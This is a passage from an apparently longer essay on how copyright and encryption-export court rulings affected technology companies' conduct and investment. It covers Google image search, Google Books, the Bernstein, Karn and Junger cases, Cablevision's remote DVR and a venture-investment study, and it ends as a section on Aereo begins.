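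Google did remove some pictures. Google's *Response Brief of Defendant-Appellee* (2010) argues that Perfect 10's complaints were often too vague to act on, but that staff typed in thousands of web addresses and dealt with one large group of complaints mostly within one to two weeks. Google had a reason to do so besides the injunction, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects search engines from damages if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing links when a copyright owner properly reports infringement.

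There is no sign that Google redesigned image search during those 15 months. FindLaw's *Google Wins the Right to Display Thumbnails and to Frame Copyrighted Material*, published about a week after the reversal, described thumbnails and frames like those in the 2006 ruling, but this is weak evidence because the description could have come from the court papers. Google's rivals also kept using thumbnails. Amazon's search site switched from Google to Microsoft as its main supplier of results in spring 2006, but Judge Matz's decision probably did not cause the switch, because Microsoft also offered thumbnails and the judge had just refused to restrain Amazon.

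The rivals had good legal reasons to wait. No court order applied to them, and the Ninth Circuit had already approved thumbnails in *Kelly*. Judge Matz had distinguished that decision on facts that did not apply to every search engine or every picture, so a rival without a program like AdSense could reasonably think that *Kelly* still protected it.

### The reversal

Judge Ikuta (2007), in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com*, accepted the server test but held that Google's thumbnails were probably fair use. She considered it a new and valuable use for a search engine to turn a picture made for entertainment into a pointer to information. Judge Matz had not found that anyone had saved a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm to the market for phone-sized images was hypothetical. He also had not found that Google's income from infringing sites was significant.

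The Ninth Circuit's original opinion required Perfect 10 to show that it would probably defeat Google's fair use defense. In December 2007, the court amended the opinion to require Google to show that the defense would probably succeed, just as Google would have to prove fair use at trial. Google still won, but the change made it easier for copyright owners to obtain preliminary injunctions in later cases.

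The appeals court sent back to the trial court the question of whether Google was liable for knowingly helping users reach infringing sites. Judge Matz denied Perfect 10 a second injunction in July 2010, and the two sides later agreed to end the case, with each paying its own costs, according to a docket published by Justia.

### Field v. Google and the opt-out defense

Blake Field, a lawyer and writer in Nevada, sued Google in 2004 for offering cached copies of his work. He sought $2.55 million in statutory damages for 51 works, or $50,000 for each. Field had put the works on his own website, knowing that Google would copy them. He had set up his robots.txt file to allow crawlers and had chosen not to use the noarchive tag.

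In January 2006, a month before the Perfect 10 ruling, the trial judge granted Google summary judgment. He reasoned that Field knew how to prevent cached copies and that his silence gave Google permission, or an *implied license*. He also held that the cached copies were fair use. Field did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed either conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Search Engines* discusses the decision alongside *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* as part of the developing law on search.

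The ruling in Field v. Google approved an existing practice, so Google did not need to change anything after it won. Google had offered cached pages since the late 1990s, and search engines already honored the noarchive tag. Google had also removed the cached copies of Field's pages when it learned of the lawsuit.

The decision gave other defendants an argument to copy. A trial judge in Philadelphia relied on it two months later when he dismissed a similar claim in *Parker v. Google*, and Google cited both decisions in its 2010 brief against Perfect 10. But Field was an unusually weak plaintiff, because he had practically arranged the copying himself. His silence is weak evidence of consent by an owner who has never heard of the noarchive tag, and no evidence of consent by one whose work appears on someone else's website.

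A similar argument later succeeded in Germany. A trial court in Hamburg ruled against Google's thumbnails in 2008, but in a separate case in April 2010 the country's highest civil court ruled for Google, holding that an artist who put pictures online without blocking search engines had consented to thumbnails.

### Belgian newspapers leave Google and return

Copiepresse, which represented French- and German-language newspapers in Belgium, objected to Google News and to Google's cached copies of articles. Google News displayed headlines and short extracts, and the cached copies sometimes let people read articles after the newspapers had put them behind a paywall.

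On September 5, 2006, after a hearing at which Google did not appear, a Brussels trial court ordered the company to remove the newspapers' articles, photographs and graphics from Google News and the cache. Google had ten days from formal notice of the order to comply, after which it would owe €1 million for each day of delay. It also had to publish the judgment on the home pages of its Belgian search and news sites for five days, or pay €500,000 a day for any delay.

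Google removed the articles later that month. It initially refused to publish the judgment, but did so after the court rejected its request to lift that requirement. The removal came within days of the deadline and was clearly caused by the order. Perfect 10's injunction had no comparable effect, partly because it carried no fixed daily fine and partly because dropping a known newspaper is much easier than finding thousands of scattered pictures.

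Google also dropped the newspapers from ordinary search results on its Belgian site, which Copiepresse had not wanted, and they lost readers. In February 2007, the court heard Google's side and confirmed the infringement, but cut the penalty to €25,000 a day. It also rejected Google's opt-out argument, because copyright requires permission in advance and doesn't just let owners object.

Although the publishers had won the legal argument, they accepted an opt-out system in practice. Their newspapers returned to Google's search results in May 2007 and used the noarchive tag to prevent cached copies. The publishers needed the traffic, and the tag gave them most of what they wanted.

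The dispute resumed after a Brussels appeals court upheld the decision in May 2011. In July, Google removed the newspapers from its search results, saying that the judgment required it. The publishers called this retaliation. Google restored the newspapers within days, after the publishers agreed not to claim penalties for their inclusion in search results. In a settlement in December 2012, Google agreed to pay the publishers' legal costs and buy advertising from them, but it did not agree to pay for the right to copy.

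### Google Books before any ruling

In December 2004, Google announced that it would scan millions of books from the New York Public Library and four university libraries. Users would be able to search the full text, but they would see only a few short extracts, called *snippets*, from books under copyright. Google did not ask the copyright owners for permission.

In August 2005, Google paused its scanning of books under copyright until November so that publishers could list any they wanted left out. The Authors Guild sued in September and five large publishers sued in October, but Google resumed scanning in November. CopyCense (2006), a copyright news site, listed a *New York Times* headline linking the Perfect 10 ruling to the book project, but Google kept scanning after that ruling too.

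Stopping the scanning would not have removed Google's liability for books it had already copied. If only one million of them qualified for statutory damages, minimum awards of $750 each would have totaled $750 million. Google could survive that, and it had a reasonable fair use argument based on *Kelly*. Microsoft was more cautious and scanned mainly books that were out of copyright or whose owners had agreed. It closed its project in May 2008 after about 750,000 books, citing business reasons. Both companies were rich and made their choices before any court had ruled on book scanning, so the difference shows how much depended on their willingness to take risks.

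### The library that never opened

In October 2008, Google and the plaintiffs proposed a $125 million settlement that went far beyond search. Google would sell access to complete out-of-print books, offer subscriptions to universities and give each public library a free terminal. Authors and publishers would receive 63% of the revenue. The settlement would also cover copyright owners who did nothing, including those nobody could find.

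The Google Books settlement needed a judge's approval because it was a class action settlement, which would bind even copyright owners who had not signed it. On March 22, 2011, Judge Denny Chin rejected it. He objected that it would license future sales that had little to do with the original lawsuit, give Google a large advantage over competitors and take rights from owners who had never agreed. He suggested an opt-in settlement instead, but that would have excluded the many books whose owners could not be found.

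By then, Google had scanned more than 12 million books. Judge Chin did not order it to stop, and it continued. But the refusal ended the planned digital library, because Google had no other way to obtain so many licenses at once. Some university libraries reported in 2012 that Google was scanning fewer of their books. The loss of future sales may have contributed, but Google had also already copied many of the books that were easiest to obtain.

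The publishers settled separately in October 2012. In November 2013, eight years after the Authors Guild sued, Judge Chin ruled that Google's scanning of the books and display of snippets were fair use. He cited *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, so the rulings on thumbnails helped justify copying entire libraries. The Second Circuit affirmed his decision in October 2015 in an opinion by Judge Leval, who had ruled against Texaco's photocopying in 1992. Leval emphasized that snippets informed readers about a book without providing a useful substitute for it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2016, and AI developers later relied on it. Google could keep its scans and its search service, but it had no right to sell the full text of books whose copyright owners had not agreed.

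## Encryption software and US export rules, 1995–2000

In the 1990s, a graduate student, an engineer and a law professor brought the three main lawsuits against the US government over its restrictions on exporting strong encryption. A win for these plaintiffs could have helped a technology spread, whereas in the copyright disputes a win for the plaintiffs threatened to stop one from spreading. Software companies did not bring the suits but stood to gain if the government lost. The trial judges disagreed about whether the export rules were constitutional, and the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before any appeals court had finally settled the question.

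### Key length and the export rules

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. Someone without the key can try every possible key. Programmers measure a key's length in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years, although many computers could share the work.

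After the Second World War, the main users of encryption were armed forces and governments, so the State Department listed it as a munition. An exporter needed a separate license for each product and customer, but many manufacturers sold through dealers and did not know who their final customers were. Getting a license could take weeks or months. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on what to control. Even weak encryption could hamper the agency if enough people used it, because its equipment had only a fraction of a second to check whether a message was worth recording.

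The government relaxed the limits in stages:

| From | Products the government readily approved for export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products using approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products from companies that promised to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones for finance, health care and online commerce |
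| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length |

*Key recovery* meant that someone other than the user could retrieve the key, so police with legal authority could read the user's messages. The government had tried a similar idea in 1993 with Clipper, an 80-bit system for which federal agencies would hold the keys, but few people used it.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Programmers write software as *source code*, instructions in a language that people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Most software companies sold object code and kept their source code secret. The three plaintiffs wanted to distribute source code and argued that doing so was speech protected by the First Amendment.

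Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied that the book was outside its control. A week later, he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification itself. On the constitutional claim, he assumed that source code was speech. But he concluded that the government restricted the diskette because it would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because of any idea it expressed. Courts allow this kind of *content-neutral* restriction if it serves an important interest and limits speech no more than necessary. Karn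 objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Judge Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he refused to second-guess.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to export it, and he sued in February 1995. In April 1996, less than a month after Karn lost, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code was speech and refused to dismiss Bernstein's case. In December, she held that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

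By then, the government was replacing those rules. In November, President Clinton had ordered that control over civilian encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules on December 30. The new rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless whoever posted it took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed source code remained exempt.

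Judge Patel ruled against the new regulations in August 1997. In her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), she explained that a licensing system for speech needs a firm deadline, prompt court review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court, and the regulations set no real standards for refusing a license. She also found the exemption for printed code irrational. The government's lawyers had conceded that a skilled foreigner could turn a printed program into a working one, so the rule mainly hindered people without that skill.

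Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In July 1998, an Ohio trial judge ruled for the government and expressly rejected Judge Patel's view of source code, as Samson recounts in *Peter Junger v. William M. Daley*. The judge accepted that programmers could exchange information in source code, but thought people overwhelmingly exported encryption code for its function. He also noted that academics remained free to discuss such code in print.

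| Case | Trial court result | Relief | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* | Government won, March 1996 | None | Appeals court returned the case in January 1997 because the rules had changed |
| *Bernstein* | Bernstein won, 1996 and 1997 | Injunction for Bernstein and people using, discussing or publishing Snuffle; stayed in September 1997 | Appeals panel affirmed in May 1999; the court withdrew that opinion in September |
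| *Junger* | Government won, July 1998 | None | Appeals court reversed in April 2000 |

### A narrow order and a moving target

Bernstein had asked Judge Patel to stop the government from enforcing the rules against anyone in the country. She thought she had that power, which the Supreme Court has since restricted in *Trump v. CASA*, but she kept the injunction narrow while the government appealed because the questions were new and complex. On September 9, she suspended even that injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It had been in force for at most 15 of the 872 days between her August ruling and the January 2000 rules.

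A company selling its own encryption software therefore gained no right to export it. Judge Patel had declared the licensing rules for encryption software unconstitutional in broad terms, but her reasoning centered on scholars who teach, publish and write to colleagues. She acknowledged that companies might export commercial software for reasons unrelated to expression. A company that relied on her opinion would have risked prosecution, perhaps before a judge who agreed with Judge Richey.

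Unlike Napster and Google, the government could rewrite the rules that a plaintiff was challenging. The President's November 1996 order stated that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for its informational value. That wording looks like a response to Judge Patel's April ruling that source code was speech. But the litigation was probably not the main reason the administration transferred the controls to the Commerce Department. It had announced its key recovery policy on October 1, and Judge Patel did not believe that it had moved the rules to escape her decisions.

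Whatever the motive, the change delayed a ruling from the appeals courts. It took effect days before Karn's appeal was argued, and the judges sent his case back without deciding the constitutional question. Two years later, he had won only the right to an evidentiary hearing, according to his own chronology, *The Applied Cryptography Case* (1999).

### What software companies did meanwhile

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Making a stronger version for Americans was expensive, especially when the two versions had to work together. Selling two versions also showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Diffie and Landau, who then worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, conclude that the export rules weakened encryption inside the United States too, although no law limited its use there.

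Some companies made two versions anyway. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1996, Lotus began giving foreign users of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but it arranged for the NSA to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

The offer of 56-bit exports gave companies a reason to promise key recovery, and in October 1996 IBM and other firms formed an IBM-led alliance to develop it. The government had planned to keep the policy for two years but dropped the key recovery condition early, in September 1998. By then, many customers wanted 128-bit keys.

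Other companies used the exemption for print. Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used much longer keys than the rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated him for over a year before dropping the case. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not object. In 1997, Zimmermann's company exported printed source code for a new version, and volunteers in Norway scanned it to rebuild the program. The company did not need to rely on *Bernstein*, because the Commerce Department's own rules exempted printed code.

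Companies could also have software written abroad. Network Associates, which had bought PGP, began selling a version built in Switzerland in 1998. RSA Data Security opened an Australian business in 1999 to sell strong encryption developed there. The rules barred Americans from helping foreigners develop such products without a license, so the overseas programmers had to work independently.

These strategies all treated the licensing rules as binding, as one would expect while the injunction was suspended. Many academic researchers ignored the rules, and Diffie and Landau report that compliance was also low among people who published open-source programs. But researchers had been ignoring the rules before Bernstein sued, so his victories cannot have started the practice.

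Companies had a practical reason to leave lawsuits to individuals. A 1996 National Research Council report, which Judge Patel quoted, found that companies were reluctant to criticize the rules openly because officials might retaliate when reviewing their next license applications. A trade association could complain to Congress without exposing any one member, and the industry put much of its effort into lobbying. The report also recommended looser controls, although much of its panel consisted of former government officials.

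### The 1999 appeal victory and the new rules

The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the government's appeal in *Bernstein* quickly, but took 17 months after the argument to decide it. On May 6, 1999, it upheld Judge Patel's decision 2–1. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code often serves a function instead of expressing ideas. According to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, he suggested the case might be suitable for the Supreme Court.

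The ruling did not immediately free companies to export. The next day, the Department of Justice warned in its *Statement on Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Decision in Encryption Case* (1999) that the export rules remained in full effect. The decision would not take effect for at least 45 days, or longer if the government asked for a rehearing, and until then anyone posting encryption software online still had to comply. FindLaw's legal commentary *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described whether the decision would remain the law as a huge "if."

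On September 16, the White House announced it would loosen the rules. Two weeks later, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel. Chief Judge Hug's order (1999) withdrew the May opinion, so Bernstein's victory on appeal lasted less than five months and never took effect.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14, 2000. It allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers, and retail products to foreign governments as well. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and Cuba, remained banned. A company had to submit a retail product for a single review, but could normally ship it after 30 days if the government had not responded. People could post publicly available source code if they notified the government.

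The change prevented a final appeals ruling in *Bernstein*. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Patel in April 2000 without holding the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too restrictive, but Patel ended the case in 2003 after government lawyers repeatedly assured her that he was free to continue his work. Karn had already agreed to let his case end. He wrote on his website that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

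Junger won a more lasting appeal decision, though only after the rules had changed. On April 4, 2000, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held for the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He did not strike down the export rules, because national security might still justify them, and he told the trial judge to consider the new version. Junger settled rather than risk his victory, according to his account on LinuxSecurity. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) notes that, with the Ninth Circuit's opinion withdrawn, Junger's case became the leading decision on the subject.

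### Did the lawsuits cause the 2000 change?

The lawsuits best explain how the new rules treated source code. The White House announced the change four months after losing in the Ninth Circuit and gave the three plaintiffs most of what they had sought. Diffie and Landau count *Bernstein* among the pressures on the government, which was glad to postpone a possible Supreme Court ruling against its controls. But they also stress the growth of open-source software. Export rules designed for a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer worked badly for programs that volunteers in many countries wrote together. The government might have exempted public source code even without the lawsuits.

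Court rulings are a weaker explanation for the looser export rules on commercial products. The Ninth Circuit had ruled on source code, while the industry mainly sold object code. The government had also relaxed its limits in September 1998, eleven weeks after it won *Junger* in the trial court and while the *Bernstein* injunction was suspended. The Justice Department did not quickly change its position after the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government in May 1999. Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about encryption that July, as McCullagh notes in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999).

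Congress was a more immediate threat. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls, known as SAFE, passed all five House committees that had to consider it. The White House announced its own change as the bill headed to the full House. Supporters lacked the votes to override a veto, so the administration could probably have blocked the bill. By acting first, it avoided that fight and kept the power to tighten the rules later. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The Information Technology Association of America's *New Clinton Administration Crypto Stance Marks Win for Industry* (1999) credited the bill's sponsors and industry supporters with the change. The association had lobbied on the issue and had a reason to praise its allies, but an article in Route Fifty (1999), a publication for government managers, also attributed the change to President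 Clinton's wish to head off legislation.

Route Fifty's other explanation was foreign competition. American companies had long complained that the rules kept them from selling encryption that customers could easily buy elsewhere, as the law firm Reed Smith (2000) told its clients. Events later in 2000 support this explanation. In June, the European Union agreed to end controls on exports between its members and to its close trading partners. In July, the White House announced a similar relaxation for exports to the EU and eight other countries. That change mainly helped companies selling finished products, which were not at issue in any of the three lawsuits.

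Public code-breaking demonstrations also weakened the case for the old limits. In a 1997 contest, volunteers sharing computers over the internet found a 56-bit key. Some of them were trying to make a political point, according to *Slouching towards crypto*. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The demonstrations gave customers good reason to reject 56-bit products. They may also have made it easier for officials to allow exports of those products in September 1998, since intelligence agencies could presumably break them too. That reasoning cannot explain why the government allowed exports of much stronger encryption in 2000.

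The pending bill and foreign competition therefore probably mattered more to software companies than the split among the trial courts. If Bernstein had lost before Judge Patel, companies would probably still have gained most of their new freedom to export in January 2000. Researchers who wanted to post their code might have had to wait longer.

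## Remote video recorders and cloud storage, 2006–2014

In March 2006, Cablevision, a cable television company in the New York area, announced a video recorder whose disks would stay in the company's own buildings, unlike Sony's recorder, which customers kept at home. A trial court barred the service in 2007, but an appeals court allowed it in 2008. Two economists later used the reversal to estimate how copyright rulings affect investment. Aereo, a start-up, built its service around the appeals court's reasoning and raised about $97 million from investors before the Supreme Court ruled against it.

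### How the remote recorder worked

Cablevision's customers would use an ordinary remote control and cable box to choose programs to record. The system split Cablevision's television signal into two streams and sent the first to customers as usual. The second passed through buffers, areas of short-term memory that held at most 1.2 seconds of each channel before new data replaced it. If a customer had asked to record a program, the system copied it from a buffer to disk space reserved for that customer. If 1,000 customers recorded the same episode, Cablevision would store 1,000 copies and later play each customer's own copy.

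A single shared copy would have taken far less storage space. In Cable News Network's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008), the television companies argued that the extra copies served no technical purpose and existed only to support Cablevision's legal theory. Time Warner Cable used one shared copy for its Start Over service, but it needed permission from the copyright owners. According to Next TV's *Cablevision to Launch Network DVR*, cable companies got that permission by agreeing to stop viewers from fast-forwarding through advertisements. Cablevision wanted to avoid such terms, and it expected to spend about $100 less per user on equipment than it would with home recorders.

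### Three infringements and a reversal

Television networks and film studios sued Cablevision in May 2006. They claimed only direct infringement, arguing that Cablevision itself copied and performed their programs. Cablevision agreed not to argue fair use. These choices made the case depend largely on who made the copies.

On March 22, 2007, Judge Denny Chin granted the plaintiffs summary judgment, finding three infringements. The Second Circuit rejected all three findings in August 2008.

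| What the system did | Judge Chin, 2007 | Second Circuit, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Held programs briefly in buffers | Cablevision made copies, because the system could produce full recordings from the buffers | These were not copies, because no data stayed longer than 1.2 seconds |
| Stored a recording for each customer | Cablevision made the copy at the customer's request | The customer made the copy |
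| Played the recording back | The performance was public, because many customers could receive the same program | The performance was not public, because only one customer could receive each transmission |

Judge Chin stressed that Cablevision owned and ran the equipment, supplied the programs and charged a monthly fee. He compared the company to the copy shops that lost the *Kinko's* and *Michigan Document Services* cases. The appeals court rejected that comparison in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008). Judge Walker explained that a copy shop's employee decides to carry out a customer's request, whereas Cablevision's system carried out commands automatically. The company was therefore more like a shop owner who charges customers to use a photocopier.

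On the third point, Walker reasoned that if a court counted everyone who might ever see a program, every transmission would be public, and even a man who sent a recording from his den to his bedroom would infringe. The court instead asked who could receive each particular transmission. The seemingly wasteful separate copies made playback private, because each one could be sent only to the subscriber who had recorded it.

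The reversal bound only courts in the Second Circuit, and it left secondary liability and fair use open because the parties had not raised them, according to *Cartoon Network LP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.*, a report to Congress (Manuel, 2009). In June 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the government had advised.

### Did the ruling delay Cablevision's launch?

The lawsuit stopped the launch nine months before Judge Chin ruled. In June 2006, Cablevision agreed not to offer the service until he had decided whether it was lawful. *Cablevision postpones networked DVR* (Blass, 2006) reported the delay that week. Cablevision kept only a technical trial in Woodbury, New York, where two servers could each handle 96 subscribers. The first launch across a whole market came 55 months after the agreement.

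| Period | Length | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 to March 2007 | 9 months | Cablevision has agreed to wait for the trial court |
| March 2007 to August 2008 | 16 months | Judge Chin's injunction bars the service without licenses |
| August 2008 to June 2009 | 11 months | Cablevision has won on appeal; the plaintiffs ask the Supreme Court to take the case |
| June 2009 to January 2011 | 19 months | The case is over |

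The injunction accounts for at most 16 of those months. Cablevision might have waited for part of that time even if it had won at trial, since the plaintiffs would almost certainly have appealed. After the reversal, its chief operating officer, Tom Rutledge, said the company was "ready to go to market" and planned to launch in early 2009. Cablevision missed that date, and Cablefax's *DOJ Let DVR Case Stand* reported a new target of summer 2009. Next TV's *Cablevision to Launch RS-DVR Service in April* reported a target of April 2010. Until then, Cablevision had confined its trials to its Long Island campus and some employees' homes.

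Cablevision launched the recorder across the Bronx on January 18, 2011, for $10.95 a month, according to Next TV's *Cablevision Rolls RS-DVR in Bronx*. Industry sources named an Israeli company as a main supplier, whereas the 2006 system had used a different firm's servers. Cablevision may have had to rebuild the product, which would help explain why the longest part of the delay came after it had won the case.

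### What share prices showed

Lerner and Rafert tested how investors in cloud companies reacted to both Cablevision rulings. Many of these companies store files for their customers, and Judge Chin's reasoning could have made them liable for copies their customers made. The event study covered publicly traded American cloud companies on the day of each ruling and the day after.

| | Trial ruling, March 2007 | Reversal, August 2008 |
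|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22 | 25 |
| Average unusual return, by two methods | −0.57% and −0.48% | +1.16% and +1.36% |
| Companies with positive returns | 7 or 8, depending on the method | 18 |
| Tests significant at the 5% level | None of four | All four |

The fall after the trial ruling was small enough to be due to chance. Only one test, which compared the number of companies that rose with the number that fell, came close to the usual 5% significance threshold. If the ruling had made no difference, a split that uneven would have had a 5.7% probability.

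Lerner and Rafert conclude that the trial ruling contained little new information. It received little press coverage and was consistent with earlier decisions, including a 1991 ruling against a company that sent films electronically to hotel rooms. In *Consumer-Directed DVR Service Infringes Copyright*, written the week of the ruling, law professor Goldman (2007) likewise wrote that courts had repeatedly refused to excuse companies for merely carrying out customers' instructions. When the appeals court reversed the ruling, Goldman observed in *“DVR as a Service” Isn’t Copyright Infringement* that it had to override a lot of precedent, which fits the stronger market reaction in 2008.

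CDT, a digital rights group that had opposed Judge Chin's ruling, called the ruling a serious threat to cloud computing (CDT 2009). This is consistent with the share prices, because investors who already believed the law was hostile to such services would have valued the shares lower before the ruling in March 2007.

The study may also have been too small to detect a real effect. Some of its companies, such as Amazon, earned most of their money outside cloud services, so even an important cloud ruling would have moved their shares only slightly. The positive result also needs caution, because the study measured all 25 companies over the same two days. American shares rose almost 3% on the second day for unrelated reasons. Both methods subtract the market's movement, but other news about technology companies could still have lifted the whole group at once.

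### The investment comparison

Lerner and Rafert then asked whether the reversal increased venture capital investment, expecting investors to worry less about lawsuits afterwards. Investors told them that licenses could not easily resolve that worry, because negotiating with so many suspicious copyright owners cost too much.

The study covered investments in 243 cloud companies and compared the United States with the European Union, where the American ruling did not apply. It used data from the ten quarters before the reversal and the ten quarters starting in July 2008, the first month of the quarter in which the reversal came.

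| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarterly cloud investment before | $131.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Average quarterly cloud investment after | $184.7 million | $8.9 million |
| Growth | 41% | 27% |
| Cloud share of venture investment in information technology (IT) before | 3.18% | 1.17% |
| Cloud share after | 6.34% | 1.76% |
| Increase in share | 3.16 points | 0.59 points |

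Their main difference-in-differences model uses the shares, because total venture investment rises and falls for many reasons. With their estimates filled in, the simplest version is

cloud share = 1.17 + 2.01 × US + 0.59 × After + 2.57 × (US × After),

where the share is a percentage, "US" is 1 for the United States and 0 for the European Union, and "After" is 1 from the third quarter of 2008 and 0 before it. The first number is Europe's starting share. The second is America's head start, and the third is the increase that both regions had in common. The last number, 2.57 percentage points, is the extra American increase, which the model attributes to the reversal.

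Applied to all American venture investment in IT, the extra 2.57 points come to about $730 million over two and a half years, or $728 million after adjusting for economic growth and broadband use. When Lerner and Rafert modeled dollars instead of shares, they estimated $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion.

Several further tests support their interpretation. A wider group of internet companies showed no similar increase in the United States. The effect was clear for companies that rented out storage and computing power, whose systems might hold copyrighted files, but statistically insignificant for those that sold finished software. Cloud companies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the decision was binding, gained more than those in other states.

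### How much of the increase came from the reversal?

The estimate depends heavily on how one compares a large market with a tiny one. If American cloud investment had grown by 27%, as Europe's did, it would have reached about $166 million a quarter. Actual investment was about $18 million a quarter higher, a difference of roughly $180 million over ten quarters, which is one-fourth of the lowest published estimate.

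The share model gives a larger figure partly because other American technology investment shrank, so cloud's share almost doubled while cloud investment rose 41%. The problem with the dollar model is that the American market was almost 19 times as large as Europe's, so it would have gained far more dollars even if both had grown at the same rate.

European cloud companies raised only $88.7 million in the ten quarters after the reversal, including $34.0 million in a single quarter. Without that quarter, the quarterly average would have been about $6.1 million, and European investment would have fallen instead of rising. Leaving it out would strengthen Lerner and Rafert's conclusion, but because one or two deals can reverse the European trend, Europe is a poor comparison group for estimating what would have happened in America.

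Lehman Brothers also collapsed six weeks after the reversal, so nearly all of the later period falls in the financial crisis or the recovery. Using shares removes the effect of a general fall in investment only if the crisis affected cloud companies and other technology companies in the same proportions on both continents. Cloud services let customers rent computers instead of buying them, which could have made cloud companies especially attractive in a recession.

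Another difficulty is that Lerner and Rafert found most of their companies by searching business descriptions for the word "cloud." They added others from lists published mainly between 2009 and 2011, when the term became fashionable. A company that stored customers' files in 2006 might have called itself a hosting business and been missed, while a similar company funded in 2010 would have been included. If American companies adopted the label faster than European ones, the data would show an American boom even if the court rulings had no effect. The results held when they left out the companies from the lists, but that test relies even more on the word "cloud."

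The American figures also did not rise until some time after the decision, as haskelecon (2012) noticed in the economics blog post *How does copyright law affect investment?* Lerner and Rafert reply that a venture investment typically takes six to twelve months to arrange and that later rounds are larger. This is reasonable, but the delay also left more time for other possible causes, such as Microsoft's launch of its Azure cloud service in November 2009.

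The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, helped pay for the research. When an earlier version of the research appeared, Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) reported that the group's members included Google and Microsoft. Both companies stood to gain from narrower copyright liability. The authors disclosed the funding and published enough figures for readers to check much of their reasoning, so the choice of data and comparison group matters more than the source of the funding.

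The study is probably right about the direction of the effect, since the share prices, the investors' accounts and the pattern across types of company all support it. The dollar figures are much less certain. They are also weak evidence about the effect of Judge Chin's ruling, because the "before" period includes five quarters on either side of it. Lerner and Rafert measured what investors did when an appeals court removed a legal risk, and some of that risk had existed before any judge ruled on Cablevision.

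### France and Germany

In May 2008, Wizzgo launched France's first online video recorder. It argued that French law allowed private copying, but the law's exception applied only if the same person made and used the copy. The French judges therefore had to decide who made the copy, much the same question the American judges had faced. On August 6, two days after Cablevision won its appeal, a Paris trial court issued the first of several orders against Wizzgo. On November 25, it ordered the company to pay more than €440,000 in damages.

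Wizzgo closed, and so did similar French services that were not under a court order. Lerner and Rafert quote a legal newsletter as saying that the others stopped immediately because of the damages. Because the services closed quickly and no other cause is obvious, this is one of the clearer cases of a trial ruling changing the conduct of companies outside the lawsuit.

In Germany, trial courts ruled against two online recorders, Shift.tv in May 2006 and Save.tv in May 2007. An appeals court in Dresden then ruled against Shift.tv but for Save.tv, and in April 2009 the Federal Court of Justice sent both cases back. Both services kept operating, and the mixed rulings gave them a reason to do so that the French companies did not have.

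Lerner and Rafert's data include too few deals to show whether these rulings discouraged cloud investment in France and Germany. They estimate that the rulings reduced investment by about $2 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million in Germany, compared with the rest of the European Union. But the data contain no German cloud investments in the ten quarters before the first German ruling or the ten quarters after it, so the estimated fall in Germany comes entirely from growth in other countries. France had no recorded investments before the Wizzgo decision and $3.6 million in the two years after it, so French investment rose, though more slowly than investment elsewhere.

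### Aereo's thousands of antennas

The television companies had warned the Supreme Court in 2008 that the Cablevision decision was a "blueprint" for avoiding licenses. Aereo's founders used it that way, choosing New York, where the decision was binding, and designing their service to fit it.

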